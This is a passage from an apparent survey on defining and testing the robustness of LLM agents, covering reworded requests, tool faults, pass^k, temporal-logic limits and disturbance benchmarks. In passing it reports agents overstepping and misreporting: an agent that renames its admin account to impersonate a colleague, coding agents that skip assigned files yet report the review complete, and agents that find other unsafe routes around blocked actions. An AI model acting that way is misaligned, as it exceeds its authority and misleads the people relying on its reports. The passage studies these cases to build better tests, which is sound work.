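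Both models are also old, although the ten newer ones in *AgentPerturb* (2026) still lost more than a fifth of their clean score on average under that benchmark's disturbances. Gupta's results show that the definition is workable and that rewording can make an agent succeed less often. They are much too limited to support Gupta's advice to expect 70–80% in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark.

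### Whether a reworded task is still the same task

Requiring the same end state is fair only if a customer who sent the reworded request would want that end state. Gupta lists nine kinds of rewording, and most of them don't change what the customer is asking for. Putting the request in the passive voice, for example, or mentioning the bag before the flight leaves it the same. This is less clear for rewordings that involve irrelevant information, corrections or relative dates.

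Suppose the customer adds, "My sister is flying on Wednesday." This may be small talk, or a hint that Wednesday would also work. An agent that stops to ask behaves sensibly, but if the test provides nobody to answer, the run ends without a booking and counts as a failure.

Whether a correction changes the task depends on when it arrives. If a user writes "Move me to Wednesday, sorry, Thursday" in a single message, the requested end state is the same as in the original request. But if the correction arrives after the agent has booked Wednesday, the agent has a new task with a different starting state, and perhaps a second change fee to pay. The new task may even be impossible. Under τ-bench's retail rules, a customer can modify a pending order only once, so an agent that has acted on the first version of a request cannot reach the original target. Gupta defines a rewording as a change to the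 task description, which suggests that the corrections came with the request, but the label "mid-task corrections" would fit both cases.

A relative date such as "tomorrow" means 15 January only if the agent takes today to be 14 January, so the tester has to control the date the agent is given.

The metamorphic relation can handle a real change to the task if the tester specifies how the end state should change. When the customer switches from Thursday to Friday, the target end state changes to match. *From Untestable to Testable* has a comparable rule for text, in which swapping two entities in a one-way relation should reverse the model's predicted relation. However, this approach requires a new target for each disturbance, so the tester can no longer use a single verifier.

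Paraphrases can alter a task unintentionally, particularly when a language model writes them. Rabanser and colleagues told their model to preserve all the original information, but some of their published examples show how hard that is. In one, a customer with three checked bags becomes a customer who says "I'll have a few bags with me", three in total. An agent could reasonably take these for hand luggage and leave the database in the wrong state. In another, the original question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and one paraphrase names France and Paris outright, which saves the agent two steps. The right answer is the same, but the easier task could hide a drop in performance caused by the informal wording.

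Some testers check for such changes. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, audited whether generated text meant the same as the original. They also had to use an older model to insert typing errors, because stronger models tended to correct the errors silently or refuse to insert them. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) analyses a failure with a changed customer persona only if the run passes a check that the task is intact and if the same agent succeeded with the default customer. Gupta reports no such check. Two tasks could account for the whole fall in Gemini's score, so two faulty rewordings could have caused it.

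### The accuracy ratio

Testers usually condense results like these into one number. Rabanser and colleagues divide the success rate under disturbance by the clean one and cap the result at 1:

robustness = min(accuracy under disturbance / clean accuracy, 1).

They calculate the ratio separately for rewordings, tool faults and data format changes. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and metrics, draws on their robustness measures. *AgentPerturb* reports the same ratio as a percentage loss, 100(C − P)/C, where C is the clean score and P is the score under disturbance. For Gemini in Gupta's test, the ratio is 141/155, or about 0.91.

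Dividing by clean accuracy follows ISO/IEC's idea that a system's robustness is relative to its own usual level. This separates robustness from ability, but a high ratio may be a poor guide to how well an agent serves its users. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench's airline tasks lists 13 agents. One that solves 32.1% of the tasks scores 1.00 for robustness to both tool faults and rewording. The most accurate agent solves 83.1% and scores 0.97 and 0.93, respectively. A customer who words a request oddly is far better off with the more accurate agent, which would solve about 77% of the reworded tasks.

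The cap stops an agent from earning extra credit for doing better when disturbed, which is often just luck. But it also hides those improvements. Seven of the 13 agents score 1.00 under tool faults, and readers can't tell from the ratio alone which of them were unaffected and which improved. That information would be useful, because an improvement of several points would suggest that a fall of the same size in another agent might also be luck.

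A more basic weakness is that losses and gains cancel. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 customer requests with the original wording and 80 with a rewording, giving a ratio of 1.0. If only 68 requests succeed with both wordings, then 12 customers no longer get what they asked for and 12 others now do. Nearly a quarter of the outcomes have changed.

A success rate can stay the same even when the results of individual attempts change. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a program that controls a household robot, with and without disturbances such as a shifted camera angle. In one camera condition, the success rate did not change, but 8 of the 80 matched attempts had a different result. Four went from success to failure and four from failure to success.

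### Counting by task and over repeated runs

A tester can avoid the cancellation by comparing results task by task. In the example, the share of clean successes that survive the rewording is 68/80, or 0.85. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives a stricter formula, which takes the worst result for each task under any of the disturbances and averages these over all tasks:

worst-case success = (1/N) Σᵢ minₘ sᵢₘ,

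where sᵢₘ is 1 if the agent solves task i under disturbance m and 0 if it fails. Counting the original wording as one of the conditions, the agent scores 0.68, compared with 0.80 for a plain average.

These scores have a different problem, which is that chance can also cause losses. Suppose an agent has an 80% probability of solving each task, whatever the wording. Between two runs of the same 100 tasks, it will lose about 100 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 successes and gain about 16 others. That is more than the 12 losses in the example, so those could be due to the rewording or to chance alone.

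Wang and colleagues dealt with this by starting both attempts in a pair from the same simulated scene and the same random seed, which fixes a program's random choices. Without a shared seed, the robot's actions were not repeatable even in identical conditions. This is harder to do with a language model that runs on a company's servers. Rabanser and colleagues turned off random word choice wherever the model allowed it, but results still varied between runs, which they attribute to causes such as changing server load.

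Statistical tests on the pairs help only partly. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), another robotics paper, uses McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs whose result changed to check whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain. With 12 losses and 12 gains, the test finds no effect. The test measures net change well but is not designed to find individual tasks that depend on the wording.

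Pass^k uses several runs of each task. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k for that task as the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. With 6 successes in 8 runs, pass^2 is 15/28, or about 0.54.

Whether pass^k measures robustness depends on which runs go into it. The table compares three hypothetical agents that each solve 80 of 100 tasks on average with either wording. The steady agent always solves the same 80 tasks. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving each task on any run. The wording-bound agent is the one from the example, assuming its results never vary. It always solves 68 tasks with both wordings, 12 only with the original and 12 only with the rewording.

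| Agent | Accuracy ratio | Clean successes kept | pass^4, one wording | pass^4, two runs with each wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Erratic | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Wording-bound | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The accuracy ratio does not distinguish the agents. The share of clean successes kept is lowest for the erratic agent, even though rewording has no effect on it. Over four runs with a single wording, the erratic agent's inconsistency is visible, but the wording-bound agent looks steady. Only the wording-bound agent scores lower when the four runs mix the two wordings, so the difference between the last two columns isolates the effect of rewording.

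Gupta's surface averages over all tasks at each strength of rewording, so it would be flat for the wording-bound agent. τ-bench comes closer to mixing the wordings, because its simulated customer words the request anew in each run. When the benchmark appeared in 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks in a single run, but its pass^8 was about 25%. Those figures reflect both the varied wording and the agent's own randomness, and separating the two would take repeated runs with the same wording.

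The outcome view is strongest when it requires, for each task, a high probability that k runs all reach an acceptable end state, with a new disturbance drawn for each run. Testers should report the same probability for undisturbed runs, so that readers can tell whether an agent is sensitive to disturbances or erratic even without them. Estimating these probabilities takes many more runs than estimating an accuracy ratio, and choosing k still requires a judgement about how reliable the agent needs to be for the job.

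### The four bookings judged by outcome

All four airline runs pass. For Run B, with its harmless swap, this is clearly the right result.

Run D passes because the agent repaired its mistake in time, but this result depends on how much of the database the verifier reads. If the airline charges for every change, the mistaken change to Wednesday leaves an extra fee in the customer's account. An exact comparison with Run A's database would then fail Run D, while a verifier that reads only the flight and the bag would pass it. A verifier that reads only a few fields can also miss errors. The check for Bob's trip to Paris looks at only one reservation, so it would pass an agent that booked him on both flights.

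Run C also passes, even though the agent skipped two checks. Yao and colleagues acknowledged this limit from the start, writing that a full score may be necessary but not sufficient for success, since an agent might process a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. Anthropic's own sketch of a refund test checks that the refund went through and also requires the agent to have called the tool that verifies the customer's identity.

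If the database also recorded the identity check, as already suggested for reachability, Run C would fail. But an agent that changed the flight before verifying the customer would still pass unless the database also recorded the time of each action. With those times included, the end state would contain much of the trajectory.

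## The view that the whole run must stay within stated limits

On this view, an agent is robust if its runs stay within limits that the tester has stated in advance, whatever the disturbance. The limits apply to the path as well as the result, but the agent may take any path within them, and the tester needs no undisturbed run for comparison. A tester who adds the time of every action to the database to catch an identity check that came too late is already judging the trajectory, and it is simpler to do so explicitly.

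### Goal, invariants, authorised actions and budget

A convenient way to state the limits comes from Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, who write the specification of a task as

S = (G, I, A, B).

G is the goal, a condition on the final state. The set I contains *invariants*, conditions that must hold throughout the run. A is the set of actions the agent may take, and B is its budget. For the airline booking, G requires a seat on Thursday's flight and one checked bag. One invariant in I might be that the customer always has a valid booking. A consists of looking up bookings, quoting prices, changing flights, adding bags and handing the customer over to staff. B might allow 30 steps and $100 in charges.

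Wang and colleagues distinguish three acceptable ways for a run to end. *Task completion* requires only that G holds in the final state, as in the outcome view. *Policy-compliant completion* also requires every action to be in A and every invariant to hold wherever it applies. Their definition does not mention B, but a run that exceeds its budget can hardly count as acceptable. In *safe termination*, the agent stops without reaching the goal in a way the specification permits, such as declining the request or passing it to a person.

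One of their examples shows what the set A adds. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code, then copy the code and start a server. Instead of looking for Turner, the agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. This run also fails on its outcome, because the agent never copied the code. But if the other colleague had replied with the location, the agent could have finished the task with the account still renamed. A tester is unlikely to think of a rule against renaming oneself after a colleague, but the run would still violate the specification, because changing the user directory is not among the authorised actions.

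Safe termination matters most when a disturbance makes the task impossible to complete properly. If the airline's identity-check tool is down, a good agent hands the customer over to staff, which counts as a failure under the outcome view. But if every handover were accepted, an agent that handed over all its customers would count as perfectly robust, so the specification must define when stopping is justified. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes a suitable requirement called "investigated non-action", in which the agent must investigate first and hold back because its findings don't support acting. For the airline, that could mean trying the identity check twice before handing the customer over to staff.

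### Robustness as a probability

Let Δ be the set of disturbances that the agent should withstand, and τ_δ the trajectory of a run under disturbance δ. The agent is robust on the task if

Pr[τ_δ is acceptable under S] ≥ 1 − α for every δ in Δ.

Here a run is "acceptable" if it finishes within the budget and complies with policy, or if it stops safely where S permits that. The failure rate the tester will tolerate is α.

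The words "for every δ" make this stricter than an average over disturbances. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) uses a related definition, in which the probability that an agent's performance falls by more than ε must be at most β. The probability is taken over disturbances up to a given size, which are changes to the model's parameters or internal states. If a definition of this kind were applied to rewordings with β = 0.1, an agent could meet it by handling nine of ten equally likely rewordings perfectly, even if it always failed on the tenth. That agent would not meet the stricter definition, which covers every rewording.

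Stricter limits take more test runs to verify. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) bounds how often a tool fails using the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method for turning a count of failures into an upper limit on the failure rate. The same calculation works for whole runs if they are independent. A tester who wants 95% confidence that α is no more than 5% needs 59 runs without a failure, or 299 if the limit is 1%. The tester needs that many runs for each disturbance.

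With a single α, a forgotten bag also counts as being as serious as a disclosed passport number. Setting a separate threshold for each requirement avoids this. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) requires an agent to reach each of its goals, and to respect their order, with a probability of at least 0.8, and to avoid a moving obstacle with a probability of at least 0.7. An airline might choose 0.9 for completing the booking and 0.999 for verifying the customer first.

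### Five kinds of limit, in temporal logic

A program can check limits on a run only if the tester writes them precisely. The usual language for this is *linear temporal logic*, which adds words about time to ordinary logic. "Always p" means that p holds at every step, and "eventually p" means that p holds now or at some later step. "p until q" means that q happens at some point and p holds at every step before it. "p unless q" is weaker because it is also true if q never happens and p holds throughout. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) applies this logic to records of agents' tool calls.

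| Kind of limit | Airline example | In temporal logic |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | The customer is never without a booking | always (valid booking) |
| Ordering rule | Verify identity before changing the booking | (no change) unless (identity verified) |
| Budget | Charges stay within $100 | always (charges ≤ $100) |
| Ban on irreversible actions | Buy no non-refundable ticket without approval | (no such purchase) unless (customer approved it) |
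| Truthful report | Confirm a flight only if it is in the database | always (if agent confirms flight, database holds it) |

The invariant rules out a path that looks harmless afterwards. An agent could cancel the Tuesday flight before booking the Thursday one. The end state would be the same as in Run A, but the customer would briefly have no flight, and if the Thursday flight sold out during that time, she would be left without one.

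With "until" in the ordering rule, the agent would have to verify every customer's identity at some point, even if the customer only asks how heavy a bag may be, whereas "unless" requires the check only if the agent changes something.

Ordering rules also have to specify what the earlier step was about. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) formalises a rule from τ-bench's retail tasks that the agent must confirm the user's identity before doing anything else. For opening an order, the formal version requires that an earlier customer lookup succeeded, that the order exists, and that it belongs to the customer found. Without the last condition, an agent could verify one customer and then read out another's order.

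Bans on irreversible actions need the same care, because approval for one purchase is not approval for another. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives the general rule that an irreversible action on any object requires an earlier approval for that same object. In tests on recorded runs from existing security benchmarks, the value of such rules depended as much on what the record contained as on what the logic could express. For example, a rule cannot establish that a customer approved a purchase if the log omits her approval.

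Whether an action is irreversible depends on where its effects go. Wang and colleagues point out that a tester can reset a database but cannot unsend a message. Retries carry the same risk, as when the agent added the bag twice. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark, UndoBench, in which simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials.

Truthful reports are the hardest of the five to check by program, because someone has to decide what the agent's sentence means. For example, "You're all set for Thursday" amounts to a claim that a booking exists. Omissions can also mislead. Wang and colleagues mention coding agents that skipped files they had been asked to review and then let the review pass as complete. A judge usually makes these checks, so the judge's reliability also matters.

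Some reasonable limits are awkward to express in temporal logic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that ordinary temporal logic has no arithmetic, so a tester who wants to cap an error rate over a moving window must either spell out the cases or, more naturally, use a richer language. "No more than one false message in any fifty" is still easy to spell out as "whenever a message is false, none of the next 49 is false." A cap of five in fifty would take a much longer formula.

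### Violations that nothing can repair

A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, and a *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. The two behave differently while a run is still in progress. Alpern and Schneider gave the distinction its standard form in *Defining Liveness* (1985), where they treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the run stops.

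A property is a safety property if every run that violates it does so at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can satisfy the property. For a liveness property, every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that satisfies it, so an unfinished run can never violate it. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of runs combines a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "no change until identity verified" combines the safety property that no change comes before verification with the liveness property that verification eventually takes place.

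All the limits in the table are safety properties, so a monitor can detect a violation as soon as it happens and can sometimes block the action that would cause it. The goal that the customer eventually gets her Thursday seat is not a safety property, because an agent that has talked for six hours without booking anything has not yet failed. Adding a budget of 30 steps makes it one, because a run that reaches its thirtieth and last step without a booking can no longer succeed. The budget B therefore gives the tester a point at which to declare failure, as well as limiting expense.

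### The four bookings under stated limits

Run A satisfies the airline's rules. So does Run B, because no rule concerns the order of the flight change and the bag. In Run C, the agent breaks two ordering rules when it changes the flight at step 3 without first verifying the customer or getting her agreement to the price. Both still count as violations even though she is content later.

Whether Run D passes depends on how the tester words the limit and on the airline's terms. If the rule is that the agent never books a flight the customer did not ask for, the run violates a safety property at step 5, and correcting the booking at step 6 does not undo the violation. A more lenient rule requires the agent to eventually correct any wrong booking at no cost to the customer. Run D passes under this rule if changes are free and fails if the airline charges a second fee.

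The lenient rule still depends partly on luck, because the correction worked only because Thursday's flight still had room. A tester who wants to judge the agent's conduct can instead ask whether the booking was certain to be reversible when the agent made it, for example because the airline was holding a Thursday seat for the customer. Run D is then acceptable only if such a hold existed and any correction was free. To apply this version, the tester needs a record of the fare terms and any held seats, which a list of tool calls doesn't include.

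### What one run can show, and what takes two

None of these judgements required looking at another run, which distinguishes this view from the per-step view. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call this kind of requirement a *trace property*, meaning that each run meets or breaks it on its own. One of their examples is a security rule that a program may not write to the network after reading a file. A single run with a file read followed by a network write is enough to prove a violation.

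A *hyperproperty* concerns a set of runs taken together. "Same as the clean run" is of this kind. Written out in full, it says:

for all runs τ and τ′, if the two requests mean the same, then always (τ and τ′ take the same action).

A counterexample is a pair of runs, such as A and B, and neither has to contain anything wrong. Clarkson and Schneider use the term *k-safety* for safety requirements that a tester can refute with at most k runs, so this requirement is 2-safety. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (2022) applies the idea to testing. It introduces NOMOS, a language for writing such requirements, in which each test case for a k-safety property consists of k inputs to the model.

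Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, counts robustness among the requirements that "cannot be judged in terms of individual system executions". He means robustness in the engineering sense, a guarantee that disturbances will not push a system far from its expected trajectory. Checking this requires comparing the disturbed run with an undisturbed one. When robustness means staying within stated limits, the run is compared with the specification instead, so no second run is needed.

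The line between checking one run and comparing two is not entirely sharp, because a tester can record one clean run and use it as a fixed reference for each new run. For single responses, *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) similarly classes robustness around one given input as an ordinary safety property and robustness across all inputs as a hyperproperty. If an agent chooses its words partly at random, however, the recorded run is only one of many possible clean runs, so a new run may differ from it even when the agent is robust.

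The definition with 1 − α is not a trace property either. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a requirement that the mean response time over all runs be under one second. One slow run does not violate it, because faster runs may bring the mean down. Similarly, one unacceptable booking does not show that an agent's failure rate exceeds 5%. Each run can be judged acceptable or not on its own, but judging the agent's failure rate requires many runs.

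Even so, judging each run on its own has a large practical advantage. The airline can check a real customer's conversation against its rules as it happens, without a clean run for comparison and without replaying the conversation in different wording, neither of which is possible with a real customer.

### From yes or no to a margin

A run that spends $99 of a $100 budget and one that spends $10 both pass. Engineers who control physical machines distinguish such cases by replacing the pass or fail result with a number. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, define the margin of a signal, such as a temperature or a position recorded over time, as how much the signal can be disturbed before the result changes. The margin is positive if the signal satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it.

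One of their examples has only two time points. The signal must stay between 1 and 2 until it drops below 1, without going below 0. The signal (1, 0.5) has a margin of 0.5, because its second value could rise by anything less than 0.5 and still be below 1. The signal (1.7, 1.3) has a margin of −0.3, since its second value is 0.3 too high.

In practice, testers compute the margin from the parts of a formula. The margin of "charges ≤ $100" at one step is 100 minus the charges so far. "Always" takes the minimum over all steps, "eventually" the maximum, "and" the smaller of two margins, and "or" the larger. Fainekos and Pappas proved that the result may understate how much disturbance the signal can tolerate but never overstates it. They worked in metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to operators such as "always" and "eventually". According to *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for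 robot planning and control* (2026), the related *signal temporal logic*, introduced in 2004 for continuous signals, has had a margin of the same kind since 2010.

Suppose the airline charges $45 for each flight change and $30 for a bag. In Run A, the charges rise from 0 to $45 and then to $75, so the margin is 100 − 75 = 25. In Run D, they rise to $45, $90 and then $120, so the margin is −20. After the second change, only $10 remained below the limit, and a monitor could have stopped the agent before it added the bag. If the airline waives the fee for the correction, Run D has the same margin as Run A.

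Margins work well for money, time and step counts, but much less well for the rest of a specification. An identity check, for example, either came before the flight change or did not. We could measure how much later the check could have come, as robotics researchers do with margins in time, but a check at step 4 protects the customer as well as one at step 1. Margins in different units are also hard to combine, because the smaller of "25 dollars" and "3 steps" has no meaning until someone decides how many dollars a step is worth.

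The margin also protects only against changes to the recorded signal, whereas rewording a request changes the input. A small change in the weather usually moves a thermostat's readings only a little, but a one-word change to a request may lead an agent to change the flight twice, which takes the margin from 25 to −20. A comfortable margin in the clean run is therefore no evidence that the agent will withstand a rewording. The margin is still useful as an early warning within a run, and for numbers that language models produce themselves. *Confidence over Time* (2026), for example, applies signal temporal logic to a model's confidence at each step of its reasoning.

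### Whether rules multiply and forbid good paths

Rules are laborious to write and easy to get wrong. One sentence of τ-bench's retail policy became a formula with three conditions for a single tool, and a service desk has dozens of tools. Extracting rules from business documents saves labour, but translating them into formal language is error-prone. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark, language models correctly translated between 24.8% and 34.2% of plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language.

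Rules can also exclude solutions that their author did not foresee. For complex tasks, Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* therefore recommends, much as Anthropic does, checking outcomes instead of a fixed sequence of tools, and it suggests using a judge. However, the judge must decide whether the chosen steps solved the problem "successfully and safely", and requiring safety still limits the path, even though no written rule defines that limit.

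The better reply is that a specification need not fix the order of an agent's steps. *ToolSandbox* (2024), a benchmark for conversational tool use, scores an agent by *milestones*, events that must occur, and *minefields*, events that must not. The milestones are only partly ordered. In one task, the agent must search the user's contacts and complete another preparatory step, in either order, before sending a message. It may do anything else in between, but if a minefield event occurs, the whole run scores zero.

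The six actions of Run A show how much freedom this leaves. The agent must read the booking before quoting the price, quote the price before getting confirmation, and have both the confirmation and the identity check before making either change. Of the 720 possible orders, 8 satisfy these conditions. If the airline also requires verification before the agent reads the booking, only 2 remain. Each added rule should therefore prevent an identifiable harm. Checkpoints are also less restrictive when they name a condition, such as "identity verified", than when they name a tool. For example, a milestone that requires a search of the contacts would penalise an agent that already had the number from the user.

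Two studies on τ-bench differ on whether enforcing rules makes agents less useful. Kamath and colleagues built a system, Agent-C, that checks each tool call before it runs and has the model try again if the call breaks a rule. Compliance rose to 100% for every model. The share of tasks solved also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% with GPT-5. Part of that gain may come from how they define success, because they describe a task as solved only if the agent also complied with the policy. In a study that Dantas and colleagues review, blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both correctly and safely in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax" and stress that the evidence for it comes from a single study.

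The two results are compatible if the outcome depends on how the agent proceeds after a refusal. Agent-C steers the model towards a permitted call, whereas blocking an action without steering leaves the agent to look for a way around the block. Neither result is evidence against using the same rules to grade finished runs, because grading doesn't block any actions.

It is harder to decide how to treat actions that nobody anticipated. A list of authorised actions rules out the renamed account, but also a clever and harmless shortcut. A list of minefields, or forbidden actions, allows both. The list of authorised actions is the safer default for actions with lasting effects on other people's records or money. In other cases, a tester can have a person read any run that contains an unlisted action before deciding whether it failed.

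## Which disturbances a definition must cover

All three views require something to hold for every disturbance in a set, and the tester must choose that set before using any of them to judge an agent. The choice can determine which of two agents counts as more robust, as two of the 13 agents on Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* show. One keeps its full success rate when customers reword their requests, but only 72% of it when the booking system's data formats change. The other keeps its full rate when the formats change, but only 74% of it when customers reword their requests. Each agent's lower score is the lowest of the 13 for that kind of change.

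Engineers in older fields specify the conditions under which a system should work. Rabanser and colleagues recall the classical definition of reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a specified period under specified operating conditions. Nobody has specified operating conditions for agents, which may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that no designer anticipated, so the tester's set of disturbances has to stand in for specified conditions.

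### Where, how and when a disturbance occurs

*AgentPerturb*, a benchmark from October 2026, offers an orderly classification. It crosses four *targets*, the parts of the agent's information that a tester can alter, with three *types* of alteration, which makes 12 families. For the airline booking, they might look like this:

| Target | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's request | No new date | A long story about a past holiday | "Thrusday" |
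| Company procedures | The approval step left out | An old fee policy beside the current one | "Charge, then confirm" |
| Earlier conversation | No record of the agreed bag | A chat about another booking | The bag listed under the wrong passenger |
| Tool descriptions | A required argument hidden | Two near-identical "change flight" tools | The wrong name for a tool |

The last row covers what the agent reads about its tools, but not what the tools return. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) classifies failures in what tools return. An *explicit* fault produces an error message, while an *implicit* one returns a result in the right format with the wrong content, such as a negative number of items in stock. Either can be transient, so that a retry works, or permanent. Neither classification includes changes in the world, such as another passenger buying the last seat on Thursday's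 flight.

For a single response, a disturbance simply replaces x with x′. A run has many inputs, so the disturbance has to be a rule:

oₜ′ = δ(t, hₜ, oₜ).

Here oₜ is the message or tool result that the agent was about to receive at step t, hₜ is the history up to that step, and oₜ′ is what the agent receives instead. The rule may alter only the opening request, or it may apply at every turn. *AgentPerturb* sets each disturbance before the run starts. Rabanser and colleagues reword the request and also tell the simulated customer to keep the new style in later messages.

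The timing of a disturbance can matter as much as its content. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added noise at an early, middle or late stage of a run and found that most models' performance fell furthest when the noise came in the middle. They suggest that agents are still cautious at the start and have few choices left at the end, which is plausible, but they did not test it. A tester who alters only the opening request would miss the effect.

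Counting when each disturbance occurs also makes the set of possible disturbances very large. If each of six steps can have one of 12 alterations or none, a single task has 13⁶, or about 4.8 million, possible schedules of disturbance. In practice, "every disturbance" therefore has to mean every kind of disturbance on a stated list, sampled at stated points in the run.

Because the rule depends on the history, the agent's own actions partly determine which disturbances it meets. For example, a broken tool doesn't affect an agent that never calls it. Zhu and colleagues therefore attach each fault to a group of interchangeable tools, so that the first one the agent calls fails and the others keep working. They also calculate a recovery rate only over runs in which the agent met the fault, so avoiding it by chance doesn't raise the rate. Simulated customers respond to the agent's actions too,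 for example by supplying a missing date when asked. Two agents can therefore receive quite different inputs under the same rule, and the tester can hold only the rule constant.

### What a disturbance must leave intact

A disturbance is a fair test only if the tester still knows what the agent should do. In *AgentPerturb*, a second language model checks that each edit changes only one target, keeps the goal and the correct answer the same, leaves at least one path to success, and produces a task that still runs. *AgentPerturb* discards and regenerates any task that fails a check.

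The condition that a disturbance must leave the user's goal unchanged is easy to break. One of the paper's examples of an incorrect request changes the repository branch the user wants the work done on from "main" to "release". Unless something else in the task points to "main", an agent that works on "release" has done nothing wrong. The researchers were more careful when instructing their generating model, asking it for recognisable typing errors or natural self-corrections. Wang and colleagues found that contradictory instructions were the most damaging kind of user noise they tested, while vague instructions did little harm. But a contradiction, like a late correction, can change the goal, so the user may be responsible when the agent fails to reach the original end state.

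Requiring that the agent still have a path to completing the task is too strict for the whole-run view, under which safe termination also counts as a pass. Some of Zhu and colleagues' tasks allow only one sequence of tools. When a tool in that sequence fails permanently, the agent passes by recognising the problem and stopping. A tester can therefore include disturbances that make the task impossible. However, a test with an implicit fault is fair only if the agent has some way to detect the fault. If a tool reports a wrong but plausible price, and nothing else the agent can consult contradicts it, even a careful agent will pass the error on.

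Changing one thing at a time lets the tester trace a loss to its cause. If the request contains a typing error and a tool description is also wrong, the tester cannot tell from a failed run which of them mattered. Single changes are less realistic, however, because real customers also make typing errors when the booking system is slow. Testing all 66 pairs of the 12 families on 25 tasks would take 1,650 runs per model, compared with 300 for the families alone. Gupta's ReliabilityBench combines rewordings with tool faults, which is closer to ordinary use but makes failures harder to explain.

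### When the agent should ask

Unlike the other types of disturbance, removing information changes what the agent should do. If a customer writes "Please move my booking and add a bag" and the new date appears nowhere else, the agent should ask for it. Picking Thursday would be a guess, even if Thursday is the day she wanted.

A per-step measure would count that question as a departure from the clean run and penalize the agent for correct behavior. An end-state check still works if the test includes someone to answer the question, but it also passes an agent that guesses correctly. The whole-run view lets the tester forbid guessing with the rule "(no change) unless (customer has given the date)".

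*AgentPerturb* keeps the original correct answer in these cases and has a simulated user supply the missing fact once the agent asks for it. One task concerned the value that an acquisition adds to the buyer, given by

(X − Y) × Z = (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6 million dollars.

X is the multiple of earnings at which the market values the buyer, Y is the multiple the buyer pays for the target company, and Z is the target's earnings in millions of dollars. The researchers deleted X from the notes of an earlier conversation. The agent then reported 4.5 × 466 = 2,097, which is the purchase price, and did not ask any questions.

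The missing figure still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open, so the agent could respond well by either asking for the figure or looking it up. A criterion that accepts only asking would fail an agent that looked it up. A better criterion would require the agent to get a missing fact from a reliable source before acting on it.

*LHAW* (2026), a benchmark that removes information from long tasks, names two relevant faults. *Premature execution* means starting critical actions before asking about critical gaps, and *false confidence* means proceeding on an assumption without checking it. A test must also penalise needless questions, because an agent that asks about everything would never commit either fault. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), the benchmark HiL-Bench penalises both needless questions and missed ones. On the airline's desk, the undisturbed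 runs can be used to detect needless questions, since they contain every fact the agent needs and any request to repeat one is unnecessary.

### Ten models under twelve kinds of disturbance

The researchers tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two existing benchmarks. APEX-Agents contains professional tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and Toolathlon contains long tasks that span several software applications. Each model attempted every task once without a disturbance and once with a disturbance from each of the 12 families.

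| Benchmark | Average clean score | Average disturbed score | Relative loss | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 70.3 | 55.0 | 21.8% | 2.5% to 46.6% |
| Toolathlon | 25.0 | 18.4 | 26.4% | 11.6% to 55.6% |

Every model scored lower on both benchmarks when the tasks were disturbed, which is good evidence that these disturbances do harm. The figures for individual models are much less reliable because each model ran each version of a task only once. GLM-5.2, which had the largest loss on Toolathlon, solved only four of the 25 clean tasks. If it had solved three, the same disturbed score would have meant a loss of about 41% instead of 55.6%. The researchers also included only the 25 of 79 Toolathlon tasks for which they could complete all the runs within their computing budget, so these tasks may not represent the rest.

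The most harmful disturbance varied by benchmark. Among the five models with detailed scores, altered procedures and redundant material did the most damage on APEX-Agents, though several other families of disturbance were almost as harmful. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request was far worse than anything else. The researchers conclude that the target of a disturbance matters more than its type, but their evidence is thin. Across tasks, the losses from two families that share a target have an average correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.37 for families that share a type and 0.39 for families that share neither. How a model copes with one family is therefore only a moderate predictor of how it copes with another.

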